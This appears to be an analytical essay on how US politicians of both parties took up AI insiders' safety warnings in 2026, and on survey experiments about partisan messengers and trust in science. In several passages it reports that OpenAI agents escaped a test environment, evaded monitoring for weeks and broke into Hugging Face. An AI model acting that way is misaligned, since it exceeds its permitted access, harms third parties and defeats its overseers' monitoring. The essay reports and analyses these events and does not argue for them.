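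Coxon was criticised by both conservatives and Democrats. Two days after his post, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), which said the story had become "a lot more complicated" and linked it to the fight over regulation. An unnamed Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the Washington Examiner, also a conservative outlet, took Coxon at his word in *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, reporting that a former researcher had "admitted" what the companies knew.

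Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reports that President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, even though AI companies were by then asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a clash between the industry's warnings and political intransigence in Washington. At the end of the month, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson joined them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

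On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, used the warnings to criticise Anthropic, the company that Coxon had left. His letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted Coxon, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own view that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning that its product might kill them. He wanted the company to talk more about how AI can defend the country. Throughout the letter he called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump had ordered federal agencies to use.

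Moreno's question about investors was reasonable, because they ought to know how dangerous Anthropic's managers think its product is. The company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that he put at close to $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue. But his remedy would leave investors knowing less, because the company would talk less about the danger.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Party | Claim cited | Policy or action sought |
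|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez | Republican and Democrat | Models escaped a test and OpenAI failed to notice in time | A briefing |
| 3 August | Five senators, including Coons | Democrats | Models escaped, and Hugging Face needed a Chinese model to respond | Predictable federal rules that help American models stay ahead |
| By 4 September | Sanders and Casar | Independent and Democrat | Companies admit that they do not fully understand or control their systems | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
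| 9 September | Blumenthal | Democrat | Agents evaded monitoring for weeks and auditors saw only part of it | Compulsory independent audits |
| 9 September | Hawley | Republican | OpenAI reacted too weakly, and researchers fear extinction | A Senate investigation |
| 10 September | Van Hollen | Democrat | Models broke into Hugging Face | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies |
| September | Trump | Republican | None | No slowdown |
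| 5 October | Moreno | Republican | Researchers' and Amodei's estimates of catastrophe, as examples of alarmism | More emphasis on national security from Anthropic |

These politicians' treatment of the evidence did not closely follow party lines. Hawley and Moreno, both Republicans, cited Hubinger's 10%, Hawley as a reason to investigate OpenAI and Moreno as a reason to criticise Anthropic. Their proposed remedies divided more clearly by party. Every proposal in the table for a new regulator or compulsory audits came from Democrats or Sanders, although Hawley had co-sponsored Blumenthal's bill.

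### Sarah Wynn-Williams and China

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta) until 2017, got the public hearing that Coxon did not. She testified on 9 April 2025 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. An arbitrator had barred her from promoting her memoir because of her severance agreement, and Hawley said Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 each time she broke the agreement. Republicans and Democrats both treated her sympathetically, which was encouraging for insiders who fear the consequences of breaking a contract.

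The hearing's title referred to Meta's foreign relations and its statements to Congress, and China dominated the discussion. Wynn-Williams alleged that Facebook had worked with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools, hoping to enter the Chinese market, and had removed the account of a Chinese dissident living in the United States. She also said that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies from 2015. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said it does not operate its services in China.

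These claims were about events inside the company while she worked there, so they could be checked against documents. She also inferred a "straight line" from the briefings to the use of Llama, Meta's AI model, by researchers linked to China's military. But she had left years before Llama existed, and Meta let almost anyone download it, so Chinese researchers could have used it whether or not anyone had briefed their government in 2015.

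Several members went beyond her evidence by arguing that Meta had deceived Congress about China. Her testimony gave them good reason to investigate this but could not prove it alone. Proving it would have required comparing what the company's executives had told Congress with what they knew at the time. If the worry was that China's military was using Llama, the obvious policy question was whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. Three months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged such releases, partly to help American models spread abroad.

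Wynn-Williams also told Senator Marsha Blackburn that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt worthless or like failures and share that with advertisers. Her claim was relevant to a children's online safety bill that Blackburn and Blumenthal had sponsored together for years. It was directly about a product, but it competed for attention with the issue of China.

Concern about China probably helped bring the two parties together. Neither had to defend its own record, and senators could be tough on Beijing and on a technology company at the same time. An AI insider could be received as well by stressing that a rival country might steal or copy a model. But if the insider's concern is that the model behaves dangerously even when its own developer controls it, a hearing about China may leave that out, and members may come away wanting the developer to move faster.

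### Why members attach warnings to their own programmes

Members can usually act only through the committees they sit on, so they tend to fit a warning to the subject of whichever committee is available. Hawley used his subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism to question Wynn-Williams and his subcommittee on disaster management to investigate OpenAI. Ogles and Ramirez treated the break-in as a cybersecurity matter because that is their subject. Mike Gravel similarly read the Pentagon Papers to a subcommittee on public buildings, though the connection there was more strained.

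Committees also compete for control of subjects. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Most of the people Solender spoke to supported the idea, but some members resented it because it might take subjects away from their own committees. The ranking member who doubted Coxon liked it, saying it would be "a waste" to have his or her own staff learn about AI in depth if another panel could do the work.

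A congressional committee dedicated to AI would give insiders one obvious place to take a warning, with staff who understood the subject. It would also give its chair a strong interest in keeping AI in the news, and members on other committees could feel justified in ignoring technical warnings.

When Coxon's warning reached Congress, the House had four days left in session before the election, too few to pass a complicated law but enough for members to take a position. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), published by the progressive site Common Dreams, also focused on congressional inaction. Democrats had some grounds for this criticism, as Republicans controlled both chambers and their leaders showed little urgency. But blaming the other party for ignoring a warning can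 quickly make that party's voters doubt it.

Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties still had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The warnings had created momentum for the bill but had not resolved the parties' disagreements.

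Money gives members another reason to take sides. In 2026 an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, but political committees known as super PACs can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. Groups that favour lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour safety rules or want to curb the industry's power spent $44.4 million.

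AI companies and their staff gave much of the money on each side. Leading the Future, the main network opposing heavier regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the main network supporting safety rules. A candidate who criticised OpenAI or Anthropic therefore risked annoying one set of donors but might please another.

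The results are hard to interpret. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Public First's network backed candidates from both parties, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. Two other groups, which attack politicians they see as close to the AI industry, opposed a total of 11 candidates, counting those on both lists twice, and all of them lost. Gage warns that most of these targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the money may have made little difference.

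A Republican deciding whether to take up an AI warning in 2027 may still conclude that safety donors cannot protect a Republican in a bad year for the party. That would be unfortunate for the Public First network, which deliberately spent on both parties. Democrats will probably draw the opposite lesson, that warning about AI is compatible with winning, although the same caution applies.

No public evidence links a particular letter about AI to a particular donation. Moreno won his seat in 2024 with the help of about $40 million from cryptocurrency super PACs, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was one of their main funders. That money is relevant to his attack on Anthropic because the same investors fund the company's opponents, but he could easily hold the same opinion without it. Likewise, if Democrats whom the Public First network helped to elect take up a warning that suits Anthropic,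 the network's support is relevant, but they could easily hold the same opinion without it.

### The charge that warnings serve the big AI companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its biggest firms get the government to regulate in their interest. Sacks's theory was that fear produces complicated rules, which big companies can afford and start-ups can't. A safety rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

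Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its most demanding requirements. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer for small start-ups, but less so for a challenger that has just crossed the revenue threshold or expects to.

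Sacks's charge is also about motive, but people can profit from rules they sincerely believe in. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between moral and commercial supporters of a rule, after the preachers who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the illegal sellers who profited from them. A member who suspects Anthropic of having both motives can ask how a proposed rule would affect its rivals, which can be assessed without knowing what Amodei privately thinks.

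Critics on the left make a related charge. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want to slow down because they are spending money so fast. They object to Amodei's proposal, in an essay that September, to let the largest AI companies coordinate a slower pace, and they describe the companies' plans for a joint standards organisation as "cartelization". They would rather use existing laws. Their argument is stronger than Sacks's, because an agreement among the leading firms to slow down could limit competition even if all of them were sincere. But it is less convincing as an explanation of the warnings, since a company short of money would not obviously want its researchers telling investors that its product may kill them.

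The companies also disagreed with each other. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Each side can therefore accuse the other of capture. Sacks worried that only large companies could follow strict rules, while the safety groups worried that weak rules would let large companies write their own. Leading the Future repeats Sacks's argument that regulation protects established firms, though one of its biggest donors is the president of OpenAI, an established firm.

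The charge fits some people better than others. A chief executive who asks for regulation before a share sale has obvious financial interests. Coxon gave up his equity and accused his former employer of recklessness, so it is hard to see what he gained for Anthropic. Whatever the motives behind a warning, OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had every reason to be embarrassed about it. When a warning from inside a company is a forecast, a member should consider the source's interests, because there is little else to go on. When the warning is a claim about a test, the member can ask for the results.

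### Ordinary use and distortion

Politicians would say that most of what they did in September 2026 was their job. An insider may know how a model behaves but has no special knowledge of antitrust law, military budgets or Chinese politics, and nobody elected them to weigh these concerns against each other. It would be strange if Congress had to adopt an informant's preferred policy to learn of a danger. A finding that nobody attaches to a proposal may also go unused.

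Many members already had a bill, which is no reason for suspicion. Blumenthal had argued for compulsory evaluations before OpenAI's agents got loose, and the break-in was the kind of event his bill was meant to address. Rival proposals can also improve the debate. If one senator wants audits and another wants federal access, each has a reason to find the weaknesses in the other's plan.

This defence is sound but incomplete, because the person who gave the warning bears the consequences when a member overreaches. Hawley can open another investigation next month, and Sanders can introduce another bill. Coxon gave up a job and his equity, and if people come to associate his warning with a policy they dislike, he can't take it back and present it again.

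Ordinary use of a warning keeps the claim separate from the proposal, so that someone can accept one and reject the other. Blumenthal's letter does this fairly well. A Republican who opposes his bill could still use the letter's questions, such as whether OpenAI denied auditors any information they had asked for, and could check the source of each allegation in the footnotes. After citing an anonymous OpenAI employee's remark that similar incidents had "been happening for a while", Blumenthal asked for a list of them, which OpenAI can provide or refuse. He was less careful about motive. He wrote that OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit first while knowing that its changes could harm public safety, but his evidence for what OpenAI knew was weaker than his evidence for what it did.

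Another way to test whether a member's argument depends on a claim is to ask whether the argument would be weaker if the claim were false. Blumenthal's case for compulsory audits would be weaker if OpenAI had given its auditors everything. The break-in matters less to Sanders's case, because he was already calling AI an existential threat in April, three months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. He can fairly cite it as further support, but it would be misleading to suggest that it changed his mind, or that anyone who accepts that it happened must also accept a ban.

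Members distort a warning when they change its claim. Hawley's three researchers are a small example, since one person's estimate became a consensus. The "straight line" from Facebook's briefings to China's military is a larger one, because it presents a guess as something the witness had seen. Moreno quoted people accurately but treated their estimates only as evidence of bad character, without asking whether they might be right. Members can also distort a warning by attributing a policy to the insider. Reporting a failed test is not an endorsement of a pause, and an office that implies it is makes the insider answer for the office's own views.

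Omissions are harder to classify. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for a strong response to the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the groups ask for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. They mention whistleblower protection only at the end, among measures they say deserve attention but do not include in their minimum demands. The groups were open about their priorities, so this is not distortion, but an insider reading the letter would have noticed that they cited whistleblowers' accounts while treating whistleblower protection as a lower priority.

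Hawley's letter would have been stronger without the extinction estimate. His complaints that OpenAI reacted too slowly and blacked out parts of its report rest on records that he could demand and others could check. Readers who think a 10% chance of extinction is absurd, as the anonymous Democratic ranking member might, have an easy reason to dismiss the whole letter, including the questions about what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

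## How a partisan messenger changes belief in a technical claim

Someone who dismisses a safety warning because a senator from the other party announced it may be doubting the warning, the insider who raised it, or everyone who works on AI safety. These doubts do different amounts of damage. Someone who doubts one test result may change their mind when the company confirms it, but someone who has stopped trusting the insider will also discount the insider's next warning. If people stop trusting AI safety researchers in general, that also hurts researchers who never dealt with a politician.

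Polls can't easily tell these kinds of doubt apart, because people who distrust Democrats differ from other people in many other ways. Researchers can separate them with an experiment that shows several thousand people the same short news item, in which an insider reports that a model failed three of ten safety tests, and randomly varies whether the item mentions a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or no politician. Each kind of doubt would then show up in the answers to a different question.

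| What the party label damages | Question to ask | Sign of damage among the other party's voters |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | Did the model fail three of the ten tests? | Fewer say yes than when the item mentions no politician |
| Trust in the insider | Is this insider honest and well informed? | They also doubt a second claim by the same insider, with no politician involved |
| Trust in the field | How far do you trust AI safety researchers? | They also doubt a claim by a different researcher |

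The version without a politician matters because attaching a senator's name can also make the senator's own party more likely to believe the claim. If belief rises by ten percentage points among Democrats and falls by ten among Republicans, average belief barely changes, but belief depends more on party and nobody has learned anything about the model.

No published experiment seems to have done this with an AI insider. The closest ones concern a scientific journal, climate change and vaccines.

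### What endorsing Biden cost Nature

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured how this affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults online and analysed the 3,885 who leaned towards Biden or Trump. Zhang randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked both groups about *Nature*, American scientists in general and climate change.

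The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle to about the 20th percentile, and a fall of 0.15 to about the 44th.

| Statement | Change among Trump supporters | Change among Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
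| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| At least 90% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is real | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Among Trump supporters, the four falls in trust are statistically significant and the two changes in climate belief are not. Among Biden supporters, only the first gain is significant. If we treat *Nature* as the insider, the endorsement greatly reduced trust in the messenger, slightly reduced trust in the field and did not detectably reduce belief in the claim. The journal lost a good deal of trust without changing anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

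The distrust also affected behaviour. Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 37% of Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23% of those who had. People were choosing where to get information about their own health during a surge in cases, so they were probably doing more than expressing support for their side.

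The climate result is weaker evidence than it looks. The margin of error on the question about scientists' agreement runs from roughly −0.16 to +0.06, so belief could have fallen as much as trust in scientists did. Trump and Biden supporters also disagreed sharply about climate change before they read anything, and many had probably made up their minds years earlier. Voters who have never heard of a particular AI test have no settled opinion about it, so a party label may sway them more easily.

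Trust in *Nature* fell two to three times as far among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure the journal had made one. An AI researcher whom the public sees as apolitical may therefore lose more trust from a partisan association than a well-known campaigner would.

But an insider who gives a file to a senator has not endorsed a candidate, as *Nature* did. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. An insider who answers a senator's questions, or even recommends a law, should therefore lose less credibility than *Nature* did. One who appears beside the senator at an election-year rally would risk a loss much closer to the journal's.

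### Party labels on policies and messengers

Bob Inglis, a former Republican representative from South Carolina, once dismissed climate change without looking into the science. He later explained that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it". *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) quotes him and tests whether ordinary voters reason the same way.

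In a 2014 survey, 1,056 Americans each read about one of two ways to put a price on carbon emissions, either a cap-and-trade scheme, which Democrats usually favour, or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes, which some conservatives had proposed. Respondents were randomly told either that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. They then rated their support for the policy from −3 to +3.

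Democrats averaged 1.45 when their own party proposed the policy and 0.85 when Republicans did. Republicans averaged 0.67 for a Republican proposal and −0.07 for a Democratic one. The party label shifted these averages by 0.60 to 0.74 points, while the choice between the two policies made a difference of only 0.33. Republicans were also more willing to email their representative in support of a Republican proposal than a Democratic one (30% to 22%), and Democrats likewise favored Democratic proposals (43% to 30%).

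The experiment did not test whether the label changed belief in climate change, because respondents reported that belief before they read about the policy. About 70% of the Republicans accepted that climate change was happening and dangerous, but the label still changed how they felt about the policy. Every respondent saw one party label or the other, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from liking one's own party and how much from disliking the other.

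Respondents overestimated how partisan other people were. They guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82, but the actual average was −0.07. Van Boven and colleagues think this mistake worsens polarisation, because people follow what they imagine their own side believes. Inglis described giving a talk to Republicans in Utah at which nobody dared to ask a question, though people agreed with him in private. A Republican who finds an AI warning convincing could stay quiet for the same reason.

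Most people know little about solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, just as they know little about AI safety tests. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* uses a conjoint experiment to compare messengers from the respondent's own party with messengers from the other. On a scale of 0 to 10, sharing a party with the messenger raised trust in the messenger from 3.04 to 4.07 among Republicans and from 4.51 to 5.77 among Democrats. It raised support for the technology by only about 0.4 points in each party. As in Zhang's data, the party label affected opinions of the messenger much more than opinions of the subject.

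Vaccines provide the largest body of evidence. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, analysed ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020 they asked nearly 15,000 people whether they would take a hypothetical COVID vaccine, and varied who endorsed it. An endorsement from Trump cut the share willing to take it by about 9 percentage points overall, making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

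By spring 2021, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama each cut willingness to get vaccinated by about 10 points among people who were still unvaccinated, including Democrats. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. Trump had been attacking him by then, so people may have come to associate him with a party. But the comparison with the earlier sample is rough, because the later one included only unvaccinated people.

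Plain information worked differently from endorsements. In June 2021, telling people what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended about masks raised support for that policy by 6 points, with similar increases in each party. A warning about a winter surge, with facts about boosters, raised vaccinated people's intention to get a booster by about 8 points in both parties. Some other informational messages had no effect. Baxter-King and colleagues did not preregister their analyses, and they measured intentions rather than vaccinations. But the contrast between endorsements and information appeared across many experiments.

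### Speakers who go against their party

A politician's party can also make a claim more believable. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) describes a survey experiment with corrections from different partisan sources. Corrections by Republicans, whose party usually plays down climate change, were the most persuasive. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, this was true regardless of the respondent's party, and Republicans were more persuasive than scientists.

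Benegal and Scruggs suggest in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) that Republican statements affirming climate science are persuasive because they are rare and can be politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had changed his mind about climate change, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on it.

It is reasonable to give more weight to a warning about AI companies when it comes from a politician who usually defends them. A senator who attacks AI companies at every opportunity might publicise a damaging claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim from that senator would multiply the odds that it is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so a listener who started at 50% would move to 53%. A senator who usually defends the industry might publicise the claim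 30% of the time if it were true and only 5% if it were false, which would multiply the odds by 6 and move the same listener to 86%. These rates are invented, but they show that discounting a predictable critic need not be tribalism.

Other studies found smaller gains. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports that neither partisan nor consensus messages did much. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) describes a trial outside the survey setting. In October 2021 researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed millions of Americans a 27-second video of Trump speaking well of the COVID vaccine. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 in the average county that received the advertisements, or about 104,000 in total. That would be less than a dollar per vaccination, but there was roughly a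 10% chance of seeing a rise that large if the advertisements had done nothing.

It is unclear who counts as speaking against their party on AI. Hawley is a Republican, but he has criticised technology companies for so long that a letter from him to OpenAI is unsurprising. A Republican who had praised the industry would be a more informative messenger, as would a Democrat who published a damaging finding about Anthropic after benefiting from spending by an Anthropic-funded group.

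### Arguments still count

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, found no sign that party labels stop people from taking in evidence. Many political scientists used to think that labels worked roughly like this. If they did, a technical warning would be wasted on half the country as soon as a senator from the opposing party took it up.

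In a September 2021 survey, more than 5,000 people who had voted for their own party's candidate in 2020 each gave an opinion on five of 24 issues, such as tariffs, the death penalty and foreign aid. Before answering, respondents saw their party leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that Trump approved of waterboarding terrorism suspects, along with a paragraph citing a Senate report that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

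The four versions make it possible to separate the effects:

change in opinion = effect of the leader + effect of the argument + interaction

The interaction is how much the leader's position strengthens or weakens the argument's effect. If loyalty kept people from responding to arguments, a leader's opposing position would cancel much of that effect. In the data, the interaction was close to zero. People moved towards both their leader's position and the evidence, as if these were two separate pieces of information. This held across issues and kinds of voter. Brailey and Kelly repeated the analysis independently in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results.

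The leader still often had more influence than the argument. If an argument moves Republicans 3 points towards accepting a warning and the president's scorn moves them 5 points away, they end up 2 points more sceptical than they started. Without the argument they would have been 5 points more sceptical, so the evidence is worth presenting even if it seems not to persuade them.

People can also accept a factual correction without changing which policies they support. *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?* reports two experiments in which people read misleading statements by Trump about climate change, and some then read a fact-check. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate on average, though less so for Republicans than for Democrats, but did not change their policy preferences.

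*Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports less encouraging results from an experiment on messages about scientific consensus. Party identity limited the messages' effect mainly among well-informed Republicans, but messages that politicised the science weakened that effect for nearly everyone, including Democrats. An insider's claim could become less persuasive in the same way if public argument shifts from what the model did to which side the researchers are on.

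### How far this carries over to AI

The parties have not settled on opposite views of AI, as they have on climate change and vaccines. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad early support from both parties, which they explain partly by the lack of established party cues. They expect division if the parties come to define the problem differently, prefer different tools, listen to different interest groups or send the subject to different committees. A senator who publicises a warning as an argument for a new regulator, on a committee with its own long-standing disputes, could bring about several of these conditions at once.

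Opinion on AI already differs somewhat by party. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans on whether companies should moderate what AI systems produce, for instance to keep them safe or reduce bias. Green supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States favored moderation more than other voters did. Their views match what their parties' politicians say, but they may have chosen parties that already shared their values, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

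A party label could affect belief in an AI claim more than it did in the climate experiments, because most voters know little about safety tests and have few other cues to judge the claim by. The effect could also be smaller, because voters don't yet know what their own party is supposed to think. The geoengineering result suggests that labels work on unfamiliar subjects too, so it would be unwise to count on AI's novelty to weaken the effect.

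The experiments also measured reactions minutes after people read a single message. In real politics, a warning competes with replies from the company and the other party for months, and trust may recover or fall further. People judging vaccines were also deciding about their own bodies, whereas believing or doubting a claim about an AI company's test has no personal consequences for a voter, so party loyalty can have more influence.

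A direct test would be affordable. Researchers would need roughly 700 people per party for each version of the news item to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.15 standard deviations, about what Zhang found for trust in scientists. With three versions and two parties, that is about 4,200 respondents, close to the size of Zhang's study. Detecting a fall of 0.05 standard deviations would take nine times as many.

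There is less evidence on whistleblowers. *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (2021) reports an experiment with 591 people on news stories about a whistleblower scandal. Readers' views on what journalists should reveal depended on their own ideology combined with who published the story and whom it accused. Editors could change these views by being open about their decisions. The experiment suggests that people adjust their standards for journalism to suit the target, but it did not test whether they believed the whistleblower.

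People in both parties support whistleblowers in general. A 2020 Marist poll of likely voters found that 94% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans wanted stronger protection for federal employees who report fraud. Whistleblower Network News commissioned the poll and described it in *Polls Show Strong Support for Increased Whistleblower Protections Among Republican Voters*. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for such protections, found no sign that the fights around Trump's impeachment had reduced support for them, even among Republicans. But members of Congress who support protecting whistleblowers in general still attack particular ones, and voters may do the same.

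### Opinion by party in 2026

Polls show that majorities of both parties worry about AI. The most recent large poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Large majorities of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

Other pollsters have asked related questions. Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a University of Massachusetts poll on whether AI will threaten humanity's future. In early summer, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI progress. Politico asked people whether they would stop if they were building AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026)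 reports how many said they would in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives results from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation.

| Poll | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| University of Massachusetts, 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
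| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Would stop work on seeing signs of danger | 66% | 55% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |

The gap between the parties on the speed of AI was 5 points in YouGov's poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's, taken four months later. In between, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon resigned, and Trump dismissed the resulting fears. Republicans may have been following Trump, as the experiments predict. But the two organisations use different samples and wording, which alone might explain much of the difference. Repeating either poll would give better evidence.

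Opinion on AI has shifted with the party in power before. According to Pew, from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were mainly concerned about AI, until the two parties drew level in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. In the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but Republicans have since become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable (Washington Times, 2026). A Republican voter may now be slower than a Democrat to believe an insider who accuses one of these companies.

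Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. An April Fox News poll (2026) had Democrats ahead on the issue by 51% to 46% among registered voters, which was within the margin of error. Trump is the clearest partisan figure on the subject, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

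Support for regulation is also broad. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, two-thirds of whom thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. There was almost no gap between the parties on this question, compared with 65 to 76 points on most other issues. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies.

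But none of these polls asked whether people believed a particular finding, such as that a named model had escaped its test environment or failed three tests out of ten. People want regulation for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and no safety test result is likely to change that. A Republican could want strict rules on AI and still suspect that a Democratic senator had exaggerated a model's failure. The pattern on climate change was roughly the reverse. Most Republicans in the 2014 survey accepted the danger, but their support for a remedy depended on who proposed it.

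### The dispute over polarisation among safety advocates

People who campaign on AI safety disagree about whether to welcome partisan allies. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that climate campaigners let their cause be bundled with progressive demands, which confirmed what the fossil fuel industry had been telling Republicans for decades. It therefore calls agreement between the parties an "unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset, and recommends finding champions in both parties and giving each party its own reason to care. One reader replied that it would be a mistake to lose the left by courting a right that favours industry and military uses, since many people on the left already fear AI.

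The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that the worry is overdone. He says that when an issue is already popular, a partisan who embraces it looks better and the issue looks no worse. He points out that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the deployment in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock's licence-plate cameras, many right-wing commentators said they disliked him but agreed. Lovely adds that Trump may be the one person who could bring about a pause in frontier AI development, that support from people with large audiences would greatly help to persuade him, and that many of the biggest audiences are partisan. He also wants safety groups to fund the right, and agrees that it would be bad if Republicans became more hostile to AI safety.

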